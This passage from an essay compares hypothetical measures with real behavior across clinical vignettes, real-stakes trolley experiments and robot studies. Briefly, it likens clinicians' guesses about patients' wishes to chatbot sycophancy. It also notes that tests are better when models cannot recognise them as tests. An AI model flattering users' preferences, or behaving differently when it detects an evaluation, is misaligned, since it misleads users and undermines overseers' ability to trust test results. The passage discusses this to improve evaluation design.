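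Such studies would have to be large. Suppose about half of all applicants get an invitation and a Turkish name lowers the chance by 7 percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,600 applications to real employers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. To detect that a survey had understated it by half, they would need about 6,400, even if they knew the effect in the survey exactly. To test predictions about individuals, they would need several real decisions by each person who answered the survey. With employers, that would mean sending the same firm several fictitious applicants, which wastes more of its time and makes it more likely that someone notices.

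## Do clinicians treat patients as they treat written cases?

Medical research can test whether a person's answers predict that same person's behavior, which the German hiring studies could not do. Researchers give a doctor a written case, send an actor pretending to have the same symptoms to the doctor's office, and see whether the doctor handles both the same way.

*Quality of care* describes several ways to measure what clinicians do, including clinical vignettes, standardized patients, and chart review. In a vignette, the clinician works through a written case in stages, from taking a history to choosing a treatment, and researchers score the answers against medical guidelines. A standardized patient is an actor who portrays a fixed illness, usually without warning the clinician, and afterward fills in a checklist of what the clinician did. In chart review, researchers score the medical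 record of a visit.

Researchers usually treat the standardized patient as the benchmark, because every clinician meets the same case and the researchers know the right treatment. Charts are less reliable. According to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), an earlier study led by John Peabody found that charts misrepresented the doctor's diagnosis 43 percent of the time and correctly noted a second illness in only 27 percent of cases.

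### Similar averages in American clinics

In 1997, Peabody and colleagues compared the three methods at two US Veterans Affairs medical centers (*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, 2000). Of the 101 physicians they asked, 98 agreed to take part, and the researchers picked ten at random from each center. The actors presented eight cases covering four common conditions, and the vignettes matched these cases exactly. A score was the percentage of criteria for good care that the physician met. The 2004 study used the same approach at four sites, including two private medical centers, but some physicians only saw actors or only completed vignettes.

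| Study | Standardized patients | Vignettes | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, 20 physicians | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| Four sites, 116 physicians | 73% | 68% | 63% |

Peabody and colleagues concluded that vignettes are a valid measure of the quality of practice. In both studies, vignette scores were closer to the scores from the actors' visits than chart scores were, for simple and complex cases, at every site and at every level of training. In the first study, vignette scores also differed as expected between sites and between junior and senior physicians. Physicians who had already met an actor with the same case didn't seem to answer the vignette differently.

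This is good evidence that vignettes are better than charts. It also runs against the usual worry about hypothetical questions, because physicians did about 5 points more for the actors than they described on the vignette. They may do some things by habit with a patient that they forget to mention on a screen. Rethans and van Boven (1987) found something similar in *Simulated patients in general practice*. They sent actors playing patients with a urinary infection to 48 Dutch general practitioners, then mailed the doctors a written version of the case two months later. The overall scores were about the same, but a closer analysis showed that the doctors did better with the actors and took more unnecessary steps on paper.

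The 2000 paper recommends vignettes for measuring the care that a group of physicians provides. According to UCSF, Peabody went further and called them a very precise way to measure an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. Average scores can't show that vignettes measure individuals precisely, because the averages could still match if half the doctors did much better on paper than in practice and the other half did much worse.

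### Diarrhea and pneumonia in Bihar

The know-do gap is the difference between the care clinicians describe for a written case, or vignette, and the care they give. In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (2015), Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues measured this gap among 340 health care practitioners in rural Bihar, India, four in five of whom had no medical degree. In the vignette interview, one researcher described a sick two-year-old and recorded the practitioner's questions, while a second read out scripted answers. Each practitioner completed one vignette about diarrhea and one about pneumonia.

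The practitioners had also agreed to an unannounced visit within two months. An actor posed as the father of a sick child who had stayed at home, a common way to seek care in India. The researchers randomly assigned 178 practitioners to a diarrhea case and 162 to a pneumonia case.

The child with diarrhea needed oral rehydration salts, which a parent dissolves in water to prevent dehydration, but not antibiotics. The child with pneumonia needed antibiotics and an urgent referral to a hospital.

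| Treatment | Vignette | Standardized patient | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diarrhea** | | | |
| Salts, no unnecessary drugs | 3.5% | 0% | −3.5 |
| Salts plus unnecessary drugs | 68.8% | 17.4% | −51.4 |
| Potentially harmful drugs, no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% | +51.0 |
| Neither salts nor harmful drugs | 6.2% | 3.4% | −2.8 |
| No treatment | 0.6% | 7.3% | +6.7 |
| **Pneumonia** | | | |
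| Antibiotics, with or without other drugs | 83.5% | 64.2% | −19.3 |
| Other drugs, no antibiotics | 11.8% | 14.8% | +3.0 |
| No treatment | 4.7% | 21.0% | +16.3 |

In the diarrhea vignette, 72.4 percent of practitioners said they would give the salts, alone or with other drugs, but only 17.4 percent gave them to the father. The vignette predicted overprescribing much better. About 90 percent of practitioners chose unnecessary or potentially harmful drugs both in the vignette and with the father (the sum of the second and third rows). They didn't hide this habit in the interview, and some may not have recognized it, since 12.6 percent said their vignette prescription contained no antibiotics when it did.

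The table also shows how a single score can mislead. The vignette was off by 3.5 points on fully correct treatment of diarrhea, closer than in Peabody's studies, but it was off by 55 points on whether the child would get the salts at all.

Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small, based on the share of practitioners who gave drugs other than antibiotics. But the share who gave antibiotics was 19 points lower in practice than in the vignette, because a fifth of practitioners gave the child's father nothing. That may not have been worse care, since about a third asked him to bring the child in and the researchers had no data on hospital referrals. Leaving referrals aside, 13.0 percent gave the right drugs in practice, compared with 8.8 percent in the vignette.

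Tuberculosis studies found gaps as large as the one for diarrhea. Researchers sent actors with typical symptoms to providers in China and Delhi, then described the same patient to those providers in a vignette some weeks later. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, providers chose the right tests more often for the vignette than for the actor, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports that most studies using this method have found a know-do gap.

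### Why clinicians don't do what they know

*Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study of village clinics in southwestern China, divides the shortfall in care into parts. "Know" is the provider's performance on the vignette, "can" is what the medicines in stock allow, and "do" is performance with the standardized patient. If the target is perfect care, then

target − do = (target − know) + (know − can) + (can − do)

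In Bihar, 72.4 percent of clinicians named rehydration salts on the vignette, but only 17.4 percent used them in practice, 82.6 points short of the 100 percent target. Lack of knowledge accounts for 27.6 of those points. The other 55 have other causes, which could include money, haste, lack of stock or what the father seemed to want.

Experiments in India have since tested three of these explanations. In *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, Wagner (2024) reports that providers prescribed the salts 27 percentage points more often when the patient expressed a preference for them. Making sure the salts were in stock raised their use by 7 points, and removing the financial incentive made no difference on average, though it did at pharmacies. Wagner estimates that 42 percent of underprescribing is due to the belief that patients don't want the salts, 6 percent to stock shortages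 and 5 percent to financial incentives, which leaves nearly half unexplained.

*Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 2,000 standardized patient visits to study the opposite error, prescribing antibiotics to children who don't need them. Seventy percent of providers prescribed antibiotics without any sign of a bacterial infection, as did 62 percent of those who knew antibiotics were inappropriate. The researchers estimate that giving every provider perfect knowledge would cut prescribing by only 6 percentage points, while getting providers to act on what they already know would cut it by 30. This fits earlier research in Africa and elsewhere, cited in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, which found that training for working clinicians has had limited effects.

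Patients' apparent wishes mattered here too. When the actor expressed a preference for rehydration salts, antibiotic use fell by 17 points, according to Duke University. Removing the profit on the sale or supplying the salts had no meaningful effect. Providers seem to have misjudged what caregivers wanted, because 1,189 caregivers in a separate choice experiment did not prefer providers who gave antibiotics. But their choices were hypothetical, so it is less certain what they would choose when their child was sick.

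Time and effort also matter. Practitioners in Bihar spent an average of 1.6 minutes with the father of the child with diarrhea. Only 29.8 percent asked him how often the child passed stools, compared with 46.2 percent who asked in the interview.

A Dutch experiment shows that the gap can appear even when the test is a live conversation. In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) sent actors to general practitioners during normal office hours to present four complaints, such as headache and diarrhea. In 156 visits, no doctor spotted an actor. Five months later, 34 of the doctors came to a medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors. This time the doctors knew it was a test, and the researchers told them to do their best and let them take as long as they liked.

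The doctors took an average of 81.8 actions across the four cases in the test and 54.7 in their own offices. They spent about 14 minutes on each case in the test, compared with 10 in practice. The doctors could ask the actors anything in both settings, so the lack of a real exchange can't explain the difference. It must come from knowing they were being tested, the extra time or both. In the test, the doctors took 12 more actions that were obligatory under Dutch guidelines, but also 11 more that were superfluous, so more actions didn't always mean better care.

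Peabody's results and the know-do gap can therefore both be real. A vignette measures competence, what a clinician can do, but performance also depends on working conditions. Rethans and others later included this in their Cambridge Model, in which performance depends on competence, individual factors such as health and relationships, and system factors such as facilities and practice time. Physicians at the American hospitals may have had enough time and few reasons not to apply what they knew.

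This explanation is plausible, but neither side has tested it directly. Forewarning is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because participants in both Peabody's second study and the Bihar study knew that actors might visit. A better test would give American physicians a crowded schedule or send them actors who clearly hope for antibiotics. If the physicians' answers to vignettes still matched what they did in practice, the explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

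### Predicting what one doctor will do

Morrell and Roland, in *Analysis of referral behaviour*, wanted a paper test that would show which British general practitioners readily refer patients to a hospital. They wrote 21 cases that unfolded in steps. In one, a 53-year-old woman has unexpected bleeding six months after her last period. A doctor who chose not to refer her tore off a strip of paper, read that the bleeding had returned three months later, and decided again.

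Twenty doctors completed the written cases and found them realistic. But their scores correlated at only 0.17 with how often they referred real patients, and with so few doctors the true figure could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.67. When 19 of them repeated the test a year later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.69. This inconsistency would weaken any measured link with practice only a little, lowering a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.42. The mix of patients in each practice may have mattered more, since a doctor with sicker patients has to refer more of them.

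Rethans and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same cases in both settings. The doctors' total scores in the test and in practice correlated at −0.04. With 34 doctors, the true value could lie between about −0.37 and 0.30, so a strong positive link is very unlikely. The researchers found a correlation of 0.45 for a combined measure, which divided efficiency (the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory) by the length of the consultation. They concluded that tests can predict practice if scores take efficiency and time into account. But consultation length alone correlated at 0.49 between the two settings and efficiency alone at 0.08, so the test mainly distinguished quick doctors from slow ones.

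A newer Chinese study replaced the written case with a virtual patient, a computer program that simulates a consultation. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compares 146 pairs of scores from the same providers on the same cases. It uses the concordance correlation, which is 1 only if the two scores are equal in every pair and so avoids Bland and Altman's objection to ordinary correlations. Agreement was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. Most of the 720 actor visits had no matching virtual score, and the providers who completed both assessments may not be typical.

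In Bihar, practitioners' knowledge predicted some of their behavior but did not clearly predict the most important part, whether they prescribed harmful drugs. For each additional point on the diarrhea knowledge score, practitioners asked the father 3.3 percentage points more of the essential questions. Scores varied by about 2 points around the average, so this is a modest but useful difference. Knowledge of pneumonia showed no clear link with the questions practitioners asked about it. Neither score was clearly linked to less harmful prescribing, although the diarrhea estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

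An employer could use vignettes to find doctors who don't know the treatment for diarrhea and so are unlikely to give it, but a doctor who answers correctly may still not give it to patients.

### Tests of competence read as evidence of conduct

Some researchers now use vignettes to compare practice without checking them against visits. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer* compares doctors in the Baltic and Nordic countries, and justifies its use of vignettes by stating that they "have been validated as a measure of clinical practice". Peabody's studies support this for the clinics where he worked, but a comparison between countries also requires the know-do gap to be about the same size in each. Suppose 80 percent of doctors in one country say they would order a scan and 50 percent do, while in another 70 percent say so and 60 percent do. Vignettes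 would then rank the two countries in the wrong order.

A chatbot's score on a medical exam measures competence in the same sense, as does its answer when a tester asks how it would respond to a suicidal user. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study gained little from chatbots that could identify most of the illnesses on their own. The reasons for a gap between competence and practice will differ, since a chatbot doesn't hurry through its last patients of the day or earn money on the drugs it recommends. But the best-supported cause in India, a provider's guess about what the patient wants, closely resembles sycophancy in chatbots. A test in which the user shows no preference wouldn't detect it. Testers could write each case in two versions, one neutral and one in which a parent clearly hopes for antibiotics, and measure how much the advice changes.

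The Dutch results also suggest that tests should be hard to recognize. Williams and colleagues reused real conversations, which GPT-5.2 seldom identified as tests. These conversations are therefore closer to an unannounced visit than traditional safety tests are.

Even an unannounced visit shows only part of how a doctor practises. The Dutch doctors carried out 34 percent of the obligatory actions for the patient with diabetes, a far smaller share than for the other three complaints. They explained that they would normally gather information about a chronic disease over several appointments, but the actor came only once.

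## Do hypothetical moral choices match real ones?

Medical researchers can send an actor to a doctor's office and compare what the doctor does with how doctors respond to a written case. Moral philosophers rarely have that option, because many of the cases that interest them involve somebody's death. The best known is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In a common version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person.

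Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so they favor pulling the lever. Deontologists hold that some ways of causing harm are wrong even when they prevent a greater harm. Psychologists usually label the choice to pull the lever consequentialist and the choice to leave it alone deontological, whatever the person's reasons were.

### Why researchers use imagined dilemmas

Experimental philosophers give such cases to ordinary people and record their answers. According to *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), philosophers use these intuitions to develop moral theories, and psychologists use them to study moral judgment. As with other vignettes, nobody gets hurt, and the researcher can change one detail at a time. In the footbridge version, for example, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The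 numbers of deaths are the same as in the lever version, but most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man.

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, consider this contrast the main value of trolley problems. They compare the problems to an optical illusion, which can reveal how vision works without revealing who has good eyesight. If they are right, trolley problems can be useful even when a person's answer does little to predict what that person would do.

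Other researchers treat the answers to hypothetical dilemmas as a sign of people's moral commitments, but critics doubt that the scenarios are realistic enough to reveal them. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* summarizes the objection by Bauman and colleagues that people may not take such scenarios seriously and almost never face anything like them. To find out whether this affects people's answers, researchers need a real dilemma that is safe enough to use in an experiment.

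### Five mice and a button

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley-type dilemma with mice. They first sent 208 students an online questionnaire describing ten imaginary dilemmas of the same type. For each dilemma, the students rated from 1 to 5 how morally appropriate the consequentialist option was, and rated the deontological option separately. The questionnaire also measured traits that earlier studies had linked to such ratings, including empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of difficult thinking.

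One to two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time, and 192 of them completed the experiment. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the room. No shock came when the time ran out. A second experimenter explained the deception and asked the students how much they had doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they had felt.

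Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students who faced the mice, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those given the imagined version said they would. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could be from about 7 to 29 percentage points. Bostyn and colleagues did not assign students to the two groups at random, but the groups' average ratings of the consequentialist options were almost identical (2.99 and 2.97), so a difference in moral outlook probably doesn't explain the gap.

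In the group that imagined the mice, approval of the consequentialist options predicted the answer, with each extra point multiplying the odds of saying "yes" by 2.14. In the group that faced the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1 (no link). None of the personality traits predicted the real choice either, including psychopathy, which had correlated at 0.24 with approval of the consequentialist options on the questionnaire.

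Students' questionnaire answers did predict how they experienced the decision. Those who had approved more of the consequentialist options pressed the button sooner, and each additional point on the questionnaire was associated with 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales.

### How strong is the null result?

Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas "are not predictive of real-life dilemma behavior". Four groups of researchers published commentaries, which Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* The debate was about the lack of a link between students' questionnaire answers and their real choices. None of the four groups disputed that more students pressed the button than said they would.

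Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in the other don't show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this but added that their study had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, so the test couldn't show that the links were equal either.

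They still defended the null result among the students who faced the mice, calculating that the experiment had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. That is hard to reconcile with the published estimates, which imply a 95 percent interval from about 0.66 to 2.74 for the real choice. The interval includes 2.14, the estimate for the imagined choice, so the questionnaire may have predicted real choices just as well as imagined ones. The estimate for the real choice is imprecise partly because only about 31 students did not press the button.

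Bostyn and colleagues had also reported a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favor of no link, meaning that the results were 5.61 times as likely if there was no link as under their alternative hypothesis. However, that alternative assigned a probability of nearly 40 percent to effects so large that one point on the questionnaire would change the odds more than twelvefold. A modest link could therefore also produce a Bayes factor that favors no link.

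Plunkett and Greene also rescored the questionnaire. Because a real choice involves weighing two options against each other, they subtracted each student's rating of the deontological options from the rating of the consequentialist ones. The link between this score and the real choice fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077), and the Bayes factor fell to 0.95, which favors neither a link nor its absence. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction assumes the two ratings vary equally and matter equally, and they showed that the first assumption was false. They also warned against relying on a marginal result. Both objections are reasonable reasons to doubt the evidence for a link, but they don't show that no link exists.

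Finally, Bostyn and Roets argued that it hardly matters whether the link is absent or just small, because hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value either way. At the estimate of 1.35, a student who rated the consequentialist options 2 on average would press the button about 80 percent of the time, and one who rated them 4 would press it about 88 percent of the time. That difference would indeed be little help in predicting what someone will do. But at the top of the interval, the figures would be about 66 and 93 percent, which is a large difference. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer to the truth.

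### Judging an act and doing it

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019), Colman, Gold and Pulford raise a different objection, arguing that moral judgments differ from actions and that most trolley research is about judgments. The ten dilemmas measured what people thought was appropriate, while the laboratory experiment measured what students did. Someone can believe that pressing the button is right and still be unable to do it, but nobody asked the students whether it was right in either version of the mouse dilemma.

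The results from the students who imagined the mice answer part of this objection. These students also went from rating what was appropriate with human victims to saying what they would do with mice, and their ratings still predicted their answers. But they only had to say whether they would press the button, so the study can't show whether a student who left the real button alone thought that was the right thing to do. Bostyn and Roets did not dispute this point in their reply.

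Gold, Pulford and Colman asked for both judgments and actions in an experiment published in 2015 and summarized by Colman and colleagues. The victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage who would really lose a charity meal. Participants watched an animation in which five children were about to lose their meals, and they could make one other child lose a meal instead. In the standard version they did this by clicking a switch, and in the footbridge version by dragging a photo of that child into the path of the threat.

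More participants judged the action permissible in the standard version than in the footbridge version, as in earlier research with imagined trolleys. But their actions did not differ significantly between the versions, though Colman and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the actions were equally common. Participants' judgments about what was right were related to what they did. Still, the contrast between the lever and the push, which Plunkett and Greene value most, appeared clearly only in the judgments.

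People can also judge real cases differently from hypothetical ones. In 2014 experiments by Gold and colleagues, people judged a decision that could cost quiz participants their winnings, and the judgments differed depending on whether the decision was real or hypothetical. People who read about an imaginary chatbot may therefore judge it differently from people who know that a transcript came from a real user, even though neither group talks to the system.

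Another way to compare moral judgment with conduct is to study professional ethicists, who spend years thinking about what is right. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the other groups.

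Schwitzgebel and Rust covered eight issues, and for some they could check conduct directly, for example by sending professors emails that appeared to come from students. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight. How well views matched conduct varied by issue. Ethicists had the closest match of the three groups on voting and the weakest on giving to charity. Stricter opinions were therefore a poor guide to how a group would behave, although on some issues they helped to distinguish individuals.

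In the fourth commentary, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas on other grounds. They argue that few people will ever face a trolley problem, but everyone judges others who make hard decisions, and imagined cases are a natural way to study those judgments. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed, though they thought people face hard decisions more often than the commentary suggested, and counted every white lie as one. A vignette likewise suits the question of how the public will judge a chatbot for reporting a user to the police, since most people will only read about the case.

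### Money, meals and the direction of the error

As in the sociological studies, people sometimes overstate and sometimes understate what they would do, so no single adjustment would correct their answers. Colman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with charity meals, which found errors in the opposite direction from those in the mouse study.

| Decision | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
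| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Using the mouse study to correct the answers about meals would have raised figures that were already too high. The error also differed between the two countries, at 11 points among British participants and 24 among Chinese participants.

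In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave participants a choice between profiting by letting someone else receive electric shocks and giving up money to prevent them. The researchers expected people to predict that real stakes would make participants more careful not to hurt anyone, but expected to find the opposite. Bostyn and colleagues report that participants were indeed more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it.

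Colman and colleagues suggest that a "hot-cold empathy gap" could explain both this result and the mouse study. This is the economist George Loewenstein's idea that calm people fail to appreciate how a strong feeling will change their preferences. A student plausibly can't fully imagine standing in front of five frightened mice, or looking at money they could keep. But we can't use this explanation to predict which feeling will be stronger. Pity for the five mice could lead a student to press the button, while reluctance to hurt the single mouse could lead them not to.

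Bostyn and Roets attribute the opposite result for the meals to differences between the experiments. The orphans would not have had the meals without the study, so participants only decided who would miss out on a benefit. The children were also on another continent, and the consequences came weeks later. The mice were in the same room as the participants, and the harm seemed seconds away. Colman and colleagues point instead to the difference between mice and people. These explanations are guesses until an experiment varies one of these features and holds the others constant.

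It's also unclear how real the mouse dilemma seemed to the students. On average, they reported having been 55 percent certain that no shock would follow, and twelve said they had been completely certain. Hindsight may have raised these figures, because the students gave them after the timer had run out and nothing had happened. Colman and colleagues question whether the experimenters really fooled the participants. Bostyn and Roets reply that the results didn't change when they left out the most skeptical students or adjusted for everyone's level of skepticism. That helps, but the average student still seems to have considered the shock possible rather than certain.

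### Shocks to people

Later research removed this doubt by using real shocks and human recipients. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered traditional dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third person, looked them in the eyes and pressed a button on their shoulder.

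This time, the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices. The published abstract calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's own essay calls it "only very modest" and says that people's moral reasoning only roughly indicated their choices. Even a very modest link is evidence against the original claim that hypothetical answers are unrelated to conduct, and it fits the suspicion that the mouse study was too imprecise to find one. Neither the participant's distance from the possible victims nor the victims' gender had a significant effect on the choice.

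After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice about the same three people again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision did not predict the second. This can be true even though two thirds chose the same option twice, because if 79 percent of people choose one option each time and the two choices are independent, about a third will switch.

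A questionnaire about trolleys could hardly have predicted the switches, because nothing has happened to its victims beforehand. Participants also gave reasons that the standard labels, consequentialist and deontological, don't cover. One thought it was worse to suffer alone than in a pair, and another didn't want to be responsible for something fate had already decided. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticize the mouse study for treating each choice as evidence of one of these two kinds of reasoning. A student might press the button at random, by mistake or for a reason that fits neither label. They also cite a test in which five professional philosophers reviewed a widely used set of dilemmas and found that fewer than half of the dilemmas offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. (Utilitarianism is the best-known form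 of consequentialism.) If the labels are wrong, a questionnaire may fail to predict conduct because it doesn't measure the reasoning it is supposed to measure.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested predictions over a much longer period. Dickinson invited back 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. In the new task, a trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses instead of lives, and people could divert it to a side track with a different number of bonuses. They made 15 such choices, knowing that one might count for real.

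People who had always made the utilitarian choice in the dilemmas they answered long before were 13 percentage points more likely to save the larger number of bonuses in every real scenario where the numbers differed. But in half of those 12 scenarios one track was empty, so destroying the bonuses on the other may show carelessness or spite instead of a moral principle. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, which are closer to a true trolley problem, the difference shrank to 7 points and was only marginally significant. He describes the evidence from the mouse experiments, which now include a 2025 replication, as mixed.

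### Feelings, doubts and choices

The mouse study suggests that imagined cases predict who will find a decision hard better than they predict what people will decide. When its results are converted to correlations, approval of the consequentialist options has a correlation of about −0.32 with discomfort, −0.23 with doubt and −0.19 with time taken to press the button, but only about 0.06 with the choice itself. Empathy for mice similarly correlated at 0.25 with discomfort but had no detectable link with the decision.

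Part of this contrast is statistical. Discomfort had seven possible values, while the choice had only two and most students chose the same one, which makes any link with the choice look weaker. Correcting for that would raise 0.06 only to about 0.09, but so few students left the button alone that the true figure could be much higher. Doubt and discomfort were also self-reported, like the questionnaire answers, so someone who tends to answer confidently would do so both times. The reaction times don't have this problem, but they are available only for students who pressed the button.

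These correlations concern differences between people. They don't show that the feelings people report for imagined cases are as strong, on average, as those in real ones, because the published comparison of the two groups covers only their choices. Colman and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how bad an unpleasant feeling would be. Readers of a troubling chatbot conversation might likewise accurately predict which of them would be most upset by it, but exaggerate how upset they would be.

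The later studies support a weak or moderate link between imagined and real decisions, and the average imagined decision can differ from the average real one in either direction. If a reader says "I would feel uneasy and stop using this chatbot", they are probably better at predicting the unease than the stopping. Predictions may be even less accurate for a long conversation, because a chatbot user makes a choice and sees its result with every message. Participants in the shock experiment changed their minds after a single such round, having experienced only the result of their own first choice.

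## Does watching a robot predict meeting one?

A robot can do the same thing in front of a camera and in front of a person, so researchers can show one group a recording and let another group meet the robot. These comparisons come from human-robot interaction research, where the answer matters because many studies use recordings. In *M2HRI* (2026), for example, 105 people watched videos of a robot system that runs on a language model and then filled in a questionnaire. The researchers chose video so that everyone would judge identical interactions, which is also the main argument for using vignettes.

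Someone watching a robot on video, unlike someone meeting it, isn't in the same place as the robot and can't influence what it does. Only the second difference separates reading a chatbot's conversation from having one, because a text chatbot is on a screen either way. A study that changes both at once can show that videos fail to predict live reactions, but not which difference is responsible.

### Fetching a remote control and opening a door

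*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006), a pilot study from the University of Hertfordshire, is one of the earliest comparisons. Fifteen people sat in a mock living room while a robot brought them a TV remote control from the front, the left and the right. They also watched a video in which the robot brought it to an actor, and half of them saw the video first. The frontal approach was the least popular both live and on video, although the researchers had expected people to like it best.

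People gave the same answer in both settings about the robot's speed in 87 percent of cases, about their least favorite direction of approach in 85 percent and about their favorite in roughly 58 percent. Some of these answers would have matched by chance. In each setting, seven people preferred the right, six the left and one the front, so about 44 percent would have matched on their favorite direction even if each person's two answers were unrelated. Nearly everyone disliked the frontal approach, so chance alone would have produced about 74 percent agreement on the least favorite direction. Chance would have produced only 47 percent agreement on speed, so the 87 percent is much stronger evidence than the agreement on direction.

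The group's preferences were therefore exactly the same on video as in the live trial, but a particular person's choice of side on video was a poor predictor of their choice live. Woods and colleagues explain that people had no strong preference between left and right, so some might also have changed their answer between two live trials.

*VID2REAL HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger online sample, of 385 people. They watched four versions of a video in which a four-legged robot needs a passerby to open a building's door. The researchers filmed from the passerby's point of view, at the place where they later ran the live test. In one version, the robot only stops at the door. In the others, it asks for help, turns its head toward the person and then toward the door, or does both. Viewers rated the robot's social intelligence and how well the behavior of the person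 in the video matched what they would have done, which the researchers treated as a measure of willingness to help.

In the live test, 13 people met the robot that only stopped and another 13 met the one that spoke and turned its head.

| | Robot only stops | Robot speaks and turns its head |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, online (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Social intelligence, live (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |
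| Willingness to help, online (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| Opened the door, live | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

Both effects went in the same direction live as they had online. Speaking and turning its head made the robot seem more socially intelligent by 0.68 points online and 0.52 points live. But with only 26 people, the live difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 1 point, so the study can't show whether the videos accurately predicted its size. The live study also tested only the largest contrast. Online viewers were more willing to help the robot when it spoke than when it only turned its head, but the live study didn't test whether that holds at a real door.

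The videos were less informative about how often people would help the silent robot. Online viewers leaned toward helping, with an average rating of 3.37, above the midpoint of the scale, but only one of the 13 people who met the robot opened the door. An average rating can't be converted into a percentage, but even allowing for the small sample, the share of people who would help in person is unlikely to exceed about 36 percent. As with the misdirected email in Mannheim, some people may not have noticed that the robot needed help. The live participants were also younger, with an average age of 21, compared with 39 online.

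### A gallery tour for thirty people

For *Virtual reality check* (2023), Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme set up a small art gallery in a Berlin laboratory, where a wheeled robot guided visitors past five paintings. Ten people took the tour in the real gallery, ten took it in a virtual reality headset, and ten took it on a screen with a gamepad. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average trust in the robot was 83.9 in the real gallery, 78.8 in virtual reality and 81.7 on the screen. The differences were not significant, and the researchers concluded that both virtual formats are suitable for studying this kind of interaction.

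The sample was too small to support that conclusion about trust. Plomin and colleagues calculated that their test had only a 15.5 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one they observed. With ten people in each group, the difference between two settings would have had to be about 13 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The results are consistent with trust being anywhere from 7 points lower to 12 points higher in the real gallery than on the screen. The researchers also describe the reliability of the trust questionnaire as questionable.

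The researchers treated how closely people followed the robot as a sign of trust, and this did differ between the groups. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 meters behind the robot in the real gallery, 0.98 meters in virtual reality and 1.98 meters on the screen. By the fifth painting, the three groups kept about the same distance, so the result depended on when distance was measured. The early gap may have had little to do with trust, because some people were still learning to use the gamepad, and two said they stayed back to keep both the robot and the painting in view.

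Everyone on this tour could move around and ask the robot for more information, so the study tests only whether a robot on a screen can replace a real one. Even a larger version would not show whether watching can replace taking part.

### A robot in the same room

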